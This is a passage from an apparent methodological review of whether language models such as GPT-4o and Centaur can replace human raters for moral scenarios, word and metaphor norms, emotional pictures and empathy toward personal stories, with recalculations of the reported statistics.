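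How researchers ask the question also affects how closely a model's answers match the spread of human ratings. In their 2026 paper, Dillion and colleagues had models rate each scenario 500 times, as if each answer came from a new participant. They also asked the same models to estimate the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings. The distributions built from these estimates were closer to the human ones, with an average Wasserstein distance over four models of 0.80 points, against 1.22 for the repeated answers. GPT-5 came closest when asked what share of people would choose each point on the scale (0.61, against 1.10 for its repeated answers). So the models contained information about human disagreement that did not show up when they answered as participants.

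Binz and colleagues tried to go further with Centaur. They trained Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million responses by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, and it predicted behaviour better than the specialised models psychologists had built for single tasks. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, recalls that the team first presented Centaur as a unified model of human cognition and softened the claim on publication. Pirolli calls it a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that comparing outputs would give the same score to a system that thinks and one that does not. According to the paper, Centaur's defenders simply assume functionalism, the view that a mind is whatever plays the right role, regardless of what it is made of.

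These objections concern what Centaur is, and a researcher who only needs predictions could set them aside. But its makers also said that it could predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words, and the 30 reworded scenarios test that directly. Centaur's ratings correlated .61 with people's, and those of the Llama model without the extra training correlated .64, so training on 10 million human responses made no visible difference on these items.

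## Ratings of words, metaphors and emotional pictures

Single words are a simpler test of a model rater than moral scenarios, and psychologists have far more human ratings of words. They publish the average ratings as norms, and similar norms exist for phrases and pictures. To test whether people read pleasant words faster than unpleasant ones, a researcher uses norms to pick two lists that match in familiarity and concreteness, because otherwise those qualities could explain a difference in reading speed. Researchers also analyze norms directly, and have used them to show that the age at which people learn a word is related to how much the word sounds like what it means, as "slurp" does.

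Human ratings are expensive to collect. Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, estimates that ten ratings each for 40,000 words would cost at least $4,000 at the US minimum wage, even if no answers had to be discarded. Rating eleven qualities instead of one would take 4.4 million judgments. Ratings also depend on context. The word "table" is more concrete in "wooden table" than in "data table", and no list can cover every phrase in which a word appears.

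### What GPT-4 got right and wrong

Trott gave OpenAI's GPT-4 almost the same instructions that people had received for six published data sets. The model rated one item at a time with its temperature set to 0. (Temperature controls how much chance goes into a model's choice of words, and at 0 the model almost always gives its most probable answer.) The ratings correlated positively with people's on every quality, but some correlations were much higher than others:

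| Quality | Spearman correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Similarity of two words (two data sets) | .86 and .81 |
| Relatedness of two uses of the same word | .82 |
| Concreteness | .81 |
| Valence (how pleasant) | .76 |
| Imageability (how easily it calls up a mental image) | .74 |
| Age of acquisition | .72 |
| Familiarity | .71 |
| Arousal (how exciting) | .66 |
| Iconicity (how much it sounds like its meaning) | .59 |
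| Association with a gender | .47 |
| Dominance (the feeling of being in control) | .39 |

In most of the data sets that allowed the comparison, GPT-4 matched the human average at least as well as a typical individual rater did. This is a weak test, because one person's ratings are noisy. GPT-4's errors are more informative because they were systematic. It rated verbs with opposite meanings as 2.53 points more similar, on average, than people did. It also overrated the connection between unrelated meanings of the same word, such as "cape" in "red cape" and "rocky cape".

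Errors like these matter most if they change a study's result, so Trott reran some published analyses with GPT-4's ratings in place of people's. In a regression that predicted iconicity from other properties of words, no coefficient changed sign, though three of eight differed significantly in size. In another comparison, exciting words tended to be pleasant in the human ratings (a correlation of .31) but tended slightly to be unpleasant in GPT-4's (−.16). A researcher using GPT-4's ratings to study how those two qualities are related would have drawn the wrong conclusion, although the ratings of each quality correlated at least .66 with people's.

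### Larger norms, metaphors and pictures

Researchers have since used GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, to rate far more words than any group of people has. Brysbaert and colleagues collected its familiarity estimates for more than 400,000 words and expressions, which correlated .66 to .86 with different sets of human ratings. In *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2026) used the smaller GPT-4o-mini to estimate five qualities of German words. The model's concreteness estimates correlated above .85 with human ratings of several thousand words. In *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025) asked four models to rate 390 English words on 11 qualities, ten times each, and averaged the answers. Nearly half of the correlations between GPT-4o's ratings and human ratings were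 above .9.

Age of acquisition is an odd thing to ask a model about, because even the human norms are adults' guesses about their own childhoods. *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print* (2025), by Green, Kong and colleagues, reports 790,024 such guesses about when people could first read and write 11,074 early-learned words. GPT-4o's estimates correlated .67 with the human reading ages and .70 with the writing ages. Its reading ages were on average 0.98 years higher than the human ones, and about 95% of them were between 1.9 years lower and 3.8 years higher.

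Some large gaps between model and human ratings may mean that the human norms are out of date. In norms from 2012, people estimated that the word "app" is learned at 18.3 years. Green and colleagues trained a later OpenAI model further on 2,000 of those norms, and the model's estimate was 10, which is more plausible for children growing up now.

Metaphors are harder to rate than words, since "lawyers are sharks" can be unfamiliar even if both nouns are common. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) took 687 metaphors that people had already rated, 469 in Italian and 218 in English, and gave three OpenAI models the same instructions the human raters had received. They averaged the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, which gives finer distinctions than recording the most likely whole number. For "Evolution is a lottery",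 GPT-3.5 assigned a probability of .037 to 1, .768 to 2 and .195 to 3, so its rating was 2.158.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility, English | .69 | .74 | .79 |
| Familiarity, English | .64 | .56 | .61 |
| Familiarity, Italian | .20 | .42 | .65 |
| Imageability, English | .39 | .42 | .37 |
| Imageability, Italian | .38 | .46 | .65 |

The English imageability figures come from only 50 metaphors. With so few items, a correlation of .37 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly .1 to .6, so the English row can't show which model is best. The Italian rows have more items, and GPT-4o was clearly ahead in them.

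Results for emotional pictures are similar to those for words. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) had five models each rate words and pictures from published sets 20 times. For one set of pictures, GPT-4o's average ratings correlated .81 with people's for arousal and .89 for valence. Overall, correlations were lowest for arousal (.59 to .81), as they often are in word ratings, and highest for happiness (.86 to .91).

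### Humour, mental images and local words

Singapore English has hundreds of words that other English speakers don't know, such as "suay" (unlucky) and "sakar" (to flatter). For *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor* (2025), Siew, Chang and Wong had 297 students in Singapore rate 283 of these words and phrases. They then asked GPT-4o for the same ratings, using two prompts that were identical except that one had "Singapore English word/multi-word expression" where the other had "word/multi-word expression".

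| | General prompt | Prompt naming Singapore English |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | .40 | .76 |
| Arousal | .26 | .57 |
| Concreteness | .29 | .66 |
| Humour | .18 | .33 |

So the general prompt understated how well GPT-4o could rate these words. Some items, such as "sod" and "your head", also have ordinary English meanings, and the model may have rated those instead. A researcher who tried only the general prompt would have blamed the model for a problem with the prompt. Weighting the answers by their probabilities, as in the metaphor study, raised the correlations slightly further, to .78 for valence and .39 for humour.

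Siew and colleagues suggest that humour is so low because people may differ too much in what they find funny, but their own data count against this. When they split the raters into two halves, the average humour ratings of the halves correlated .91, so there was a stable consensus for the model to match, and the reliability ceiling was far above .39. Part of the problem may be that GPT-4o rated so many words at or near 3, the midpoint of the scale. Kello and colleagues also found humour among the weakest qualities, along with arousal and dominance. They point to vague instructions, since the question people answered about humour covered both the hilarious and the merely laughable. Across their 11 qualities, the models did tend to do worse where human raters disagreed more, but the relation was modest (−.32).

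The usual explanation for language models' weakness in rating imageability is that they have never seen or touched anything. Mangiaterra and colleagues found some support for this in the familiarity ratings. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at .77 for metaphors about mental qualities ("parents are shields") and .60 for metaphors about physical ones ("some singers are nightingales"). With only 62 metaphors of each kind, this difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 also did reasonably well on the imageability of single words (.74), so the weakness may have more to do with metaphors than with mental images.

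Even software built for the job does worse with less common languages. Kewenig, Skipper and Vigliocco (2025), in *A multimodal transformer-based tool for automatic generation of concreteness ratings across languages*, combined language and image models into a program that only rates concreteness. Its ratings correlated .93 with people's for English words and .85 for English phrases, but .68 for Estonian expressions. Newer chatbots may well do better than GPT-4o on all of these weak spots, but researchers would still have to check each one, because how well a model rates English concreteness gives little idea of how well it rates Singaporean humour.

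### Using the ratings to predict something else

A criterion check directly tests whether a model's ratings can replace human ratings in a study, which a correlation between the two doesn't establish. The researcher takes an outcome that human ratings predict, such as how quickly people recognise a word, and checks whether the model's ratings also predict it.

Mangiaterra and colleagues tested whether familiarity ratings predicted response times for 64 Italian metaphors. People decide faster that a metaphor makes sense if it is familiar. GPT-4o's ratings predicted the times almost as well as human ratings did, with a slope of −0.038 compared with −0.046 for humans. GPT-3.5's ratings didn't predict them.

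They also used recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, the voltage dips, and the dip (the N400) is smaller when the word is easier to make sense of. For 128 Italian metaphors, GPT-4o's familiarity ratings predicted the size of the dip over the middle and back of the head, though with a smaller slope than the human ratings (0.57 against 0.95). Only the human ratings predicted the size of the dip at the front.

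The models' imageability ratings failed this check, because none of them predicted the brain response in either region, while people's ratings predicted it in both. GPT-4o's imageability ratings for these 128 metaphors had correlated .65 with people's, so the correlation did not reveal this problem. The failure is only modest evidence against the model, because even the human imageability ratings stopped predicting the response once the analysis included several other ratings.

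The Singapore study shows more clearly how using a model's ratings can change a result. Siew and colleagues asked 56 people to decide as fast as possible whether strings of letters were real Singapore English words. People were faster with words that human raters found pleasant (valence), exciting (arousal) or concrete, and humour made no significant difference. When GPT-4o's ratings were used instead, concreteness still mattered, the effects of valence and arousal were no longer significant, and humour had the strongest effect of the four. Anyone relying on the model would have reported an effect of humour that the human ratings don't support and missed the effect of valence, even though valence was the quality on which the model agreed best with people.

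A model's ratings can also pass a criterion check for the wrong reason. In a set of almost 10,000 early-learned words, word length and frequency explained 41.8% of the variance in recognition times. Adding the new human reading ages explained another 0.4 percentage points, and adding GPT-4o's explained 0.7. GPT-4o's advantage doesn't show that its estimates of when children learn to read a word are more accurate. Green and colleagues suspect that the estimates draw on things like how often a word occurs in text, which affects reading speed regardless of when the word was learned. The advantage disappeared with a larger and more varied set of words.

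### How norms get into the training data

Many of the human ratings in these comparisons were online before the companies trained their models, so the training text may have included them, a problem called contamination. A research team might post its norms as a spreadsheet of words and their average ratings. A company might then collect that spreadsheet, or an article that prints part of it, with other web text to train a model. Training adjusts the model to better predict each next piece of text. If one row pairs "grasshopper" with 4.91, its published concreteness on a five-point scale, training on that row makes the model slightly more likely to produce a high number after "grasshopper".

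When a researcher asks how concrete a grasshopper is, the model may answer 5 partly because it saw the published ratings in training. Its correlation with those ratings then partly measures memory, and won't carry over to words that nobody has rated, which are the words the researcher wanted a model for.

The practical guide by Conde and colleagues describes three ways to deal with the possibility that a model's training data included the human norms. For the few models whose makers publish the training text, researchers can search that text for the norms. For commercial models, they can use human ratings that are very unlikely to be in the training data, ideally ones collected for the purpose. Ratings published after the model's stated training cutoff are second best, since nobody outside the company can verify the date. Researchers can also use detection methods, which try to determine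 from a model's answers whether it was trained on a particular text, for instance by giving it part of a data set and checking whether it reproduces the rest. These methods can miss contamination, so a negative result doesn't prove that the norms were absent from the training data.

Contamination is already well documented for personality and attitude questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested whether 21 models could recall the items of four widely used questionnaires, knew how to score them, and could choose answers that produced a requested score. Current models could do all three.

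Kello and colleagues argue that word ratings are different and that models mostly generalise from how people use words. One of their arguments is that the models almost never gave ratings with decimals, as the published averages have, even though the prompt allowed them. But Conde and colleagues mention a version of GPT-4o that still gave mostly whole numbers after researchers had trained it on 2,000 published ratings with decimals. A lack of decimals is therefore not evidence that a model hasn't learned from the published ratings.

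Kello and colleagues make a better argument from naming times, which measure how long people take to start reading a word aloud. Psychologists have published these times for decades, so a model that relied on recall should estimate them about as well as it estimates ratings. But the models' estimates explained only 10 to 15% of the variance in people's times, while four simple properties of the words explained 34%. Changing the other words in the prompt also changed the results. When the researchers grouped words by how strongly people associate them with vision, GPT-4o's correlation for vision ratings rose from .38 to .70, even though the original word lists should have been the better cue for recall.

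### Why new human ratings help

Green and colleagues tested GPT-4o before releasing their reading and writing ages, so it can't have copied them. They conclude that this rules out contamination, but GPT-4o could still have memorised the 2012 norms, which were online and contained people's ratings of the same words. In a subset of about 3,000 words, the new ages correlated .82 and .84 with the old ones, so a model that simply repeated the old norms could have done better than GPT-4o did.

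The old norms may also have influenced the level of GPT-4o's answers. When the prompt used the wording of the 2012 study, the model's average was within 0.07 years of the published average, but it was almost a year too high for the unreleased reading ages. This is suggestive at most, because reading ages may just be harder to estimate.

New ratings of new items are a stronger test of whether a model is recalling published norms. Only 9 of the 283 Singapore English items appeared in a large American word database and only 12 in a British one, so there were hardly any norms for GPT-4o to memorise. Its valence ratings still correlated .78 with people's, about the same as the correlation for GPT-4's ratings of standard English words in Trott's study. Memory of published norms can't explain much of that agreement. There is also no sign in the metaphor study that memory helped. GPT-4o's correlations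 with people were .61 for English familiarity and .37 for English imageability, where the metaphors and their human ratings were online before the models' training cutoff. The correlations were higher for the sets that were not online by then, at .79 for English comprehensibility and .65 for Italian imageability. This comparison is rough, because the sets also differ in language and in the quality rated.

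Contamination is one reason for the guide's rule against publishing unvalidated norms. The check against human ratings must use the same model, prompt, settings and rated quality as the norms. Conde and colleagues recommend checking about 1,000 items and regard a correlation below .7 as a sign that the model's ratings are of little use as a replacement. GPT-4o's Singapore ratings meet that standard only for valence, and the valence ratings then failed the criterion check.

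According to the guide, a participant gives about 1,000 ratings an hour, and averages usually become reliable with 10 to 15 raters. Checking 1,000 words against human ratings therefore takes at most about 15 hours of rating, which costs around $110 at the minimum wage used in Trott's estimate. The guide also recommends putting each item in a fresh query, because earlier words in a list can affect later ratings. If researchers have to use a list, ratings from two different orders should correlate at about .96 or higher.

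### Why twenty runs are not twenty raters

Ogg and colleagues treated the 20 runs of each model as 20 participants. They used a temperature of 1, which lets the answers vary, and asked the models to use the full range of the scale. For each word or picture, they compared the standard deviation of the 20 answers with that of people's answers, and the models' answers varied less in every comparison.

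This is compressed spread among raters. It is easy to confuse with compressed spread among items, but either can occur without the other. In the Singapore study, GPT-4o's valence ratings had a standard deviation of 1.55 across words, against 1.04 for the human averages. If people disagree about a word, their average falls near the middle of the scale, while a single model can give the same word an extreme rating. A model's ratings can therefore vary more across items than the human averages do, even if the model would give each item nearly the same rating every time.

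People rate a picture of a snake differently because some are afraid of snakes and others keep one at home. Twenty runs of GPT-4o don't differ in this way, because they use the same trained network and the same question, and only the random choice among likely answers varies. Runs can also vary if the researcher changes the prompt. When Kello and colleagues shuffled the word lists between runs, setting the temperature to 0 removed only 18 to 25% of the variation in the GPT models' ratings. Most of the rest came from the order of the words and which words appeared together. Across words, this variation correlated between about 0 and .5 with how much people disagreed, so it is a poor substitute for the standard deviations that human norms report. The standard deviation across runs is also small, so dividing by it inflates effect sizes.

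Suppose a researcher counts 20 runs of a model as 20 people. The runs give a picture an average valence rating of 4.6 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.4, while people's average rating is 4.0. The usual formula gives a standard error of $0.4/\sqrt{20} = 0.09$ and a 95% confidence interval of 4.41 to 4.79. The result looks very precise, but the interval excludes the human average.

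To see why, write the answer from run $j$ as

$$m_j = \mu + b + e_j,$$

where $\mu$ is the human average, $b$ is the model's error on this picture and $e_j$ is the random variation of that run. Averaging the runs shrinks only the last term, because $b$ is the same every time. If the model's errors average out to zero over many pictures, with standard deviation $\sigma_b$, the typical distance between the average of $k$ runs and the human average is

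$$\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}}.$$

With $\sigma_b = 0.5$, $\sigma_e = 0.4$ and 20 runs, that is 0.51, almost six times the standard error from the usual formula. With 2,000 runs, the usual formula gives 0.009, but the real figure is still 0.50. In this example, 20 runs contain as much information about the human average as 1.6 ratings with independent errors of the same total size, and adding runs can't raise this number above 1.64. A researcher can estimate $\sigma_b$ only by comparing the model's ratings with people's on a sample of items.

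Agreement between a model's runs is poor evidence that its ratings are accurate. GPT-3.5's familiarity ratings of Italian metaphors correlated .98 between two separate sessions but .20 with people's ratings.

The same mistake can produce false discoveries about the items. Suppose a researcher has a model rate ten pictures of forests and ten of city streets, 20 times each. The forests average 0.3 points higher. The standard deviation is 1.0 between pictures of the same kind and, as before, 0.4 between runs. Treating the answers as 200 independent ratings on each side gives $t = 2.8$ and $p = .006$. But there are only ten pictures on each side, and ten others might have given a different result. Averaging the runs for each picture and comparing the ten forest averages with the ten street averages gives $t = 0.67$ and $p = .51$.

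Conde and colleagues leave open how to analyse 100 answers from one model to the same question. They consider treating the answers as if one person had given them on different occasions, but note that each may be closer to an average over many people. Either way, the answers aren't equivalent to ratings from 100 people. Using several models would help somewhat, but they have learned from much of the same text and probably share some errors, which only a comparison with human ratings can detect.

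## How much empathy readers feel for a storyteller

An empathy rating reflects the reader as well as the story. An account of school bullying may deeply move someone who went through the same thing and leave another reader cold, and neither rating is wrong. A familiarity norm, by contrast, describes a word, and its average stabilizes with enough raters. Roshanaei, Rezapour and Seif El-Nasr (2024), in *Talk, Listen, Connect*, compared GPT-4o's empathy ratings with those of individual readers, which are harder to match than the averages over many people that researchers used for moral scenarios and words.

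The 756 stories were transcripts of two-minute videos in which 126 undergraduates each described the three best and three worst events of their lives. About 2,586 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read one story each, so a typical story had three or four readers. They rated their overall empathy for the storyteller from 1 to 5. They also rated affective empathy (sharing another person's feelings) and cognitive empathy (understanding another person's point of view). GPT-4o then rated the same stories.

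### The questions people and GPT-4o answered

Readers and GPT-4o answered the same overall question about how much empathy they felt for the storyteller. For affective empathy, readers rated separately how sympathetic, compassionate and moved they felt, while GPT-4o gave one rating for all three.

The questions about cognitive empathy differed more. Readers rated four statements. Two were about effort, such as trying to imagine the storyteller's perspective, and two were about finding it difficult to see the storyteller's point of view and feeling unable to relate. GPT-4o answered a single question about how far it understood the storyteller's feelings and experiences. A reader can try hard and still understand little, so the two sets of ratings may not measure the same construct.

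The rest of the prompt was also a little muddled. It described GPT-4o as an assistant designed to assess people's empathy "based on their storytelling", which sounds like a request to rate the storyteller, but the question that followed was how much empathy "you" felt. The prompt also included an example story about losing a job, with scores of 4 for overall empathy, 3.7 for affective and 3.5 for cognitive. Examples like this can shift a model's later ratings toward the example scores. Roshanaei and colleagues acknowledge that they used one model and one set of prompts, and that GPT-4o may not have interpreted the rating scale as people do.

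### Recalculating the results

| | Overall | Affective | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with readers | .25 | .325 | .019 |
| Cohen's d, as reported | −0.34 | −0.81 | −1.29 |
| Cohen's d, pooled (recalculated) | −0.41 to −0.48 | −0.94 to −1.14 | −1.81 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.386 | 0.866 | 0.917 |
| t | −16.0 | −38.3 | −61.3 |

The minus signs mean that GPT-4o's ratings were higher than people's on all three measures. The paper gives the affective correlation as .35 in one place and .325 in another. The second figure is correct, because the reported t-value is 16.3 and $r = t/\sqrt{t^2 + n - 2}$ gives .325 when $n$ is the number of ratings in this comparison.

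That number follows from the table. Dividing any of the t-values by its reported d gives about 47.5, the square root of roughly 2,256. So there were about 2,256 pairs of ratings, and the reported d is the paired version, $d_z$, with $s_D$ as its denominator. To compare it with the d-values in most other studies, it has to be converted to the pooled version:

$$d_s = d_z \frac{s_D}{s_p} = d_z\sqrt{2 - \frac{2r\,s_1 s_2}{s_p^2}}.$$

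The ratio $s_1 s_2/s_p^2$ always lies between 0 and 1, which gives the ranges in the table. For cognitive empathy, the correlation is so close to 0 that the ratio barely affects $d_s$, which is about −1.81. This makes the gap look 40% larger, even though the model is the same.

The Wasserstein distance adds little here to the difference in average ratings. GPT-4o's average cognitive rating was 0.916 points above people's, and the distance was 0.917. For overall empathy, the paper's regression gives an average human rating of 3.23 and a GPT-4o average 0.386 points higher, which is exactly the distance. When the distance equals the amount by which the model's average exceeds people's, the model's ratings are at least as high as people's at every percentile. The two distributions could still have different shapes, so subtracting 0.386 from each of GPT-4o's ratings would make the averages equal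 but might leave a sizeable distance.

How useful are these ratings for predicting what a reader will report? One way to find out is to compare GPT-4o with a rule that ignores the story and always predicts the human average. The mean squared error of GPT-4o's ratings is $s_D^2(1 + d_z^2)$. The error of the constant rule is the variance of the human ratings, $s_h^2$. Since

$$s_D^2 = (s_m - r s_h)^2 + (1 - r^2)s_h^2,$$

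where $s_m$ is the standard deviation of the model's ratings, $s_h^2$ can't be larger than $s_D^2/(1-r^2)$. For overall empathy, that makes GPT-4o's error $1.11\,s_D^2$ and the constant rule's at most $1.07\,s_D^2$. In points on the scale, GPT-4o was typically off by 1.21 and the constant rule by no more than 1.18. The constant rule wins by a much wider margin for affective and cognitive empathy. It does need some human ratings to find the average, but not many.

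Roshanaei and colleagues concluded from the correlation of .019 for cognitive empathy that GPT-4o struggles with the deeper aspects of understanding people because it lacks lived experience. The mismatched questions are a simpler explanation, and a scoring error may be another. Answers to the two statements about failure have to be reversed before they are averaged with the others. Without the reversal, a reader who answers 5, 5, 1 and 1 (made every effort, had no difficulty) and one who answers 1, 1, 5 and 5 both average 3. This would squeeze the human ratings together and could eliminate their correlation with any other measure. The human cognitive ratings did vary little, with a standard deviation of at most 0.71, but averaging four answers also narrows the spread. Until someone checks the raw data for this error, the .019 is poor evidence about what GPT-4o understands.

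### One reader is a noisy target

The correlation of .25 isn't comparable to the .95 for moral scenarios, because the .95 was measured against ratings averaged over many people. Here each human rating came from one reader, and a model given only the story can't predict how two readers of the same story will differ.

The reliability ceiling for such a model is the square root of the share of variance in readers' ratings that lies between stories. In the paper's two regressions, 26% and 13% of the leftover variance lay between stories. These are only rough estimates of that share, because both regressions mixed GPT-4o's ratings with people's and controlled for the reasons they gave. If the true share were 26%, the ceiling would be .51, and GPT-4o's correlation of .25 would imply a correlation of about .49 with the average rating a very large group of readers would give each story. If it were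 13%, the ceiling would be .36 and the implied correlation about .69.

So GPT-4o may be a mediocre judge of which stories move people, and not a hopeless one. Averaging the readers of each story before computing the correlation would already raise it, to somewhere around .36 to .40. For averages with a reliability of .9, a study would need about 26 readers per story under the first figure and 61 under the second. That would mean many fewer stories for the same money. (No plausible amount of noise would rescue the cognitive correlation. With a ceiling of .36, .019 becomes .05.)

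Shen, Mire and colleagues (2024), in *HEART-felt Narratives*, had 2,624 people each read one of 874 personal stories, with about three readers per story, and measured their empathy with a multi-item scale. Here too, empathy differed widely among readers of the same story. Part of the difference was predictable, because readers felt more empathy if they had been in a similar situation or were generally empathetic, neither of which a model could learn from the story.

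### Telling the model about the reader

Roshanaei and colleagues added a persona to the prompt that assigned GPT-4o one attribute of the reader whose rating it was supposed to match. The attribute was the reader's gender, their score for empathic concern (a tendency to feel warmth and compassion), their score for perspective taking, or how similar their own experience was to the storyteller's.

They also tried fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples. They chose 80 stories with a balanced mix of empathy ratings. One version of GPT-4o learned from the stories and their human ratings, and another also learned from the readers' attributes. These are the results for overall empathy:

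| | Correlation | d (paired) | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no persona | .250 | −0.337 | 0.386 |
| with gender | .232 | −0.401 | 0.462 |
| with empathic concern | .318 | −0.378 | 0.436 |
| with perspective taking | .286 | −0.385 | 0.484 |
| with similar experience | .346 | −0.458 | 0.541 |
| Fine-tuned on stories only | .213 | −0.288 | 0.494 |
| Fine-tuned on stories and attributes | .219 | 0.007 | 0.324 |
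| with gender | .202 | −0.054 | 0.326 |
| with empathic concern | .310 | −0.113 | 0.327 |
| with perspective taking | .291 | −0.165 | 0.394 |
| with similar experience | .352 | −0.049 | 0.248 |

Without fine-tuning, every persona except gender raised the correlation, and every persona pushed the ratings further above the human ones. A small part of the change in d comes from its denominator, because a higher correlation shrinks the standard deviation of the differences. For the similar-experience persona, the higher correlation alone would have moved d from −0.337 to about −0.36 if the spreads had stayed the same, but the actual figure was −0.458. The Wasserstein distance, which has no such denominator, also rose. This prompt ranked best of the five on correlation and worst on the means, so a researcher who checked only one of these would judge it very differently depending on which they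 chose.

The gain from telling the model how similar a reader's experience was to the story is also less impressive than it looks. Readers rated similarity and empathy in the same survey, just after reading the story, so anything that raises both ratings, such as a good mood or a tendency to choose high numbers, helps the model predict one from the other. The fair comparison is with a simple regression that predicts empathy from the similarity score. A researcher who wants to avoid recruiting readers also can't use this persona, because people have to read the story before they can rate its similarity to their own experience.

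Gender and general empathy scores don't have this problem, because a researcher can collect them once and reuse them for any number of stories. Adding empathic concern raised the correlation from .250 to .318, a modest but more useful gain. Adding gender lowered it slightly, which could easily be chance.

### What fine-tuning on 80 stories changed

Roshanaei and colleagues say the version fine-tuned on stories and attributes shows "near-complete alignment in overall empathy distribution". Their evidence is a d of 0.007, a t-test with $p = .74$ and a Wasserstein distance that dropped to 0.324. The d and the t-test compare only means.

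The claim is well supported for the mean. The fine-tuned model's average rating was within a few hundredths of a point of people's. A non-significant t-test wouldn't be enough by itself to show that the averages are equivalent, but with this many ratings the result could also have passed an equivalence test. The 90% confidence interval for d runs from about −0.03 to 0.04, well inside even a strict margin of 0.1.

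The claim is wrong about the distribution, because fine-tuning reduced the Wasserstein distance only from 0.386 to 0.324. Before fine-tuning, the distance came from the model's ratings being too high. Afterwards, it must have come from a difference in shape, since matching the readers' distribution would require moving some of the model's ratings up by a third of a point or more and others down. The correlation was .219, so the model's ratings accounted for about 5% of the variance in readers' ratings, slightly less than before.

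Subtracting 0.386 from all of the original GPT-4o's answers would have done as well on these two measures, since the mean would match the human mean and the correlation would stay at .250. The human ratings for the 80 training stories would have been enough to estimate that correction to within about 0.2 points. This kind of correction is cheaper than fine-tuning and easier to explain in a methods section, so anyone proposing fine-tuning as a fix should show that fine-tuning does better.

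The version fine-tuned on stories alone did worse, with its correlation falling to .213 and its distance rising to 0.494. Only the gap between means improved, but Roshanaei and colleagues still report "stronger alignment". For cognitive empathy, fine-tuning on stories and attributes shrank the gap between means from d = −1.29 to d = −0.467 but left the correlation at about zero. The model's ratings were closer to people's on average, but they still didn't track which stories people rated higher.

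The last row of the table is the best result in the study, with the highest correlation, the smallest distance and a d near zero. Fine-tuning corrected the level of the ratings, but it barely changed the correlation with the similar-experience persona, which was .346 before and .352 after. The correlation improved only when the prompt included information about the reader.

### The p-values

Roshanaei and colleagues label their p-values "adjusted" but don't explain, in the paper or its supplement, what they adjusted for. The values appear to be uncorrected. For the fine-tuned model with the similar-experience persona, $t = -2.323$ gives a two-sided p-value of .020 without correction, and they report $p < .02$. The .74 they report for the version without a persona also matches the uncorrected p-value for $t = 0.33$.

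A Bonferroni correction for the five fine-tuned versions would raise the p-value for t = −2.323 from .020 to .10, and the difference between the model and people would no longer be significant. No correction would matter for the t-values of −16 or −61.

The tests also treat the 2,256 pairs as independent, although they come from fewer than 700 stories. If GPT-4o rates a story too high, the error affects the pairs for all three or four of that story's readers. The usual correction multiplies the variance of the mean by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of ratings per story and $\rho$ is the correlation between differences within a story. With $m = 3.4$ and $\rho = .26$, taken from the paper's regression, this factor is 1.62, which changes $t$ from −2.32 to −1.82 ($p = .07$). Each student also contributed six stories, which may reduce the effective sample size further. These problems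 don't undermine the main finding that GPT-4o's ratings were too high, but the small differences among the fine-tuned versions are not worth interpreting.

### Shared experience

One of the paper's main findings is that GPT-4o's empathy ratings depend less than people's on having something in common with the storyteller. Readers and GPT-4o chose reasons for their ratings from a list, and a regression related those reasons to the ratings. For people, choosing a similar emotional experience went with more empathy (a coefficient of 0.119). For GPT-4o, the coefficient was 0.127 lower, which puts it close to zero. Similar personality and details also went with more empathy in people, but not in GPT-4o.

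Other evidence is consistent with the human half of this result. In *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (2026), 31 older adults each read four health stories written by a language model. For the stories without humour, the average empathy rating was 6.26 out of 7 when the story was fixed and 6.65 when it was personalised to the reader. More than half of all the empathy ratings were 7s, so there was little room for a larger effect.

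The half about GPT-4o is harder to interpret. GPT-4o has no personal history to compare with the storyteller's, so it's unclear what a tick beside "had a similar emotional experience to me" would mean. The worked example in the prompt had that reason ticked, along with similar personality, so GPT-4o may have been copying the example. When the prompt instead stated how similar the reader's experience was, GPT-4o's ratings followed people's more closely, so the model could evidently use information about shared experience.

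The abstract of the journal version by Roshanaei and colleagues (October 2025) describes AI-generated responses as less influenced by emotional vividness and shared experience than people's, but the coefficients in their preprint point the other way for vividness. Calling the story vivid went with 0.094 more empathy in people and 0.164 more in GPT-4o, and calling it emotional went with 0.206 and 0.309 more. The coefficient for calling it dramatic was about four times as large for GPT-4o as for people (0.161 against 0.038), while calling it exciting went with slightly higher ratings from people and lower ratings from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ratings also correlated better with people's for bad events than for good ones, although it overestimated people's empathy for the bad ones. A model that relies heavily on emotional language would produce this pattern.

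### Would these two people empathise with each other?

Another way to study empathy with a model is to compare two stories. *Modeling Empathic Similarity in Personal Narratives* (2023) defines empathic similarity as how much the narrators of two stories would empathise with each other. Someone lonely in a small town might well empathise with someone isolated at a new job, even though their stories share few words.

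The researchers collected 1,568 personal stories and formed 2,000 pairs. Two people rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 4, using ChatGPT's summaries because reading the full stories was too much work. The raters had to guess at the feelings of two strangers, and they agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .14. ChatGPT's ratings (from the 2023 model, GPT-3.5) had a Spearman correlation of .22 with the human ratings, and it was less likely than people to rate a pair as similar. The paper concludes that language models can't replace human annotators for this task.

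The ratings are too noisy to show that. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one rater, the average of two has a reliability of about .25, which limits a model's expected correlation with it to about .50. A correlation of .22 with these averages would then mean a correlation of about .44 with the consensus of a large panel. That is still weak, and GPT-3.5 is a very old model. But even a newer model that predicted the consensus perfectly could hardly get above .5 on this data set, and a reader who didn't know about this limit would think it had failed.

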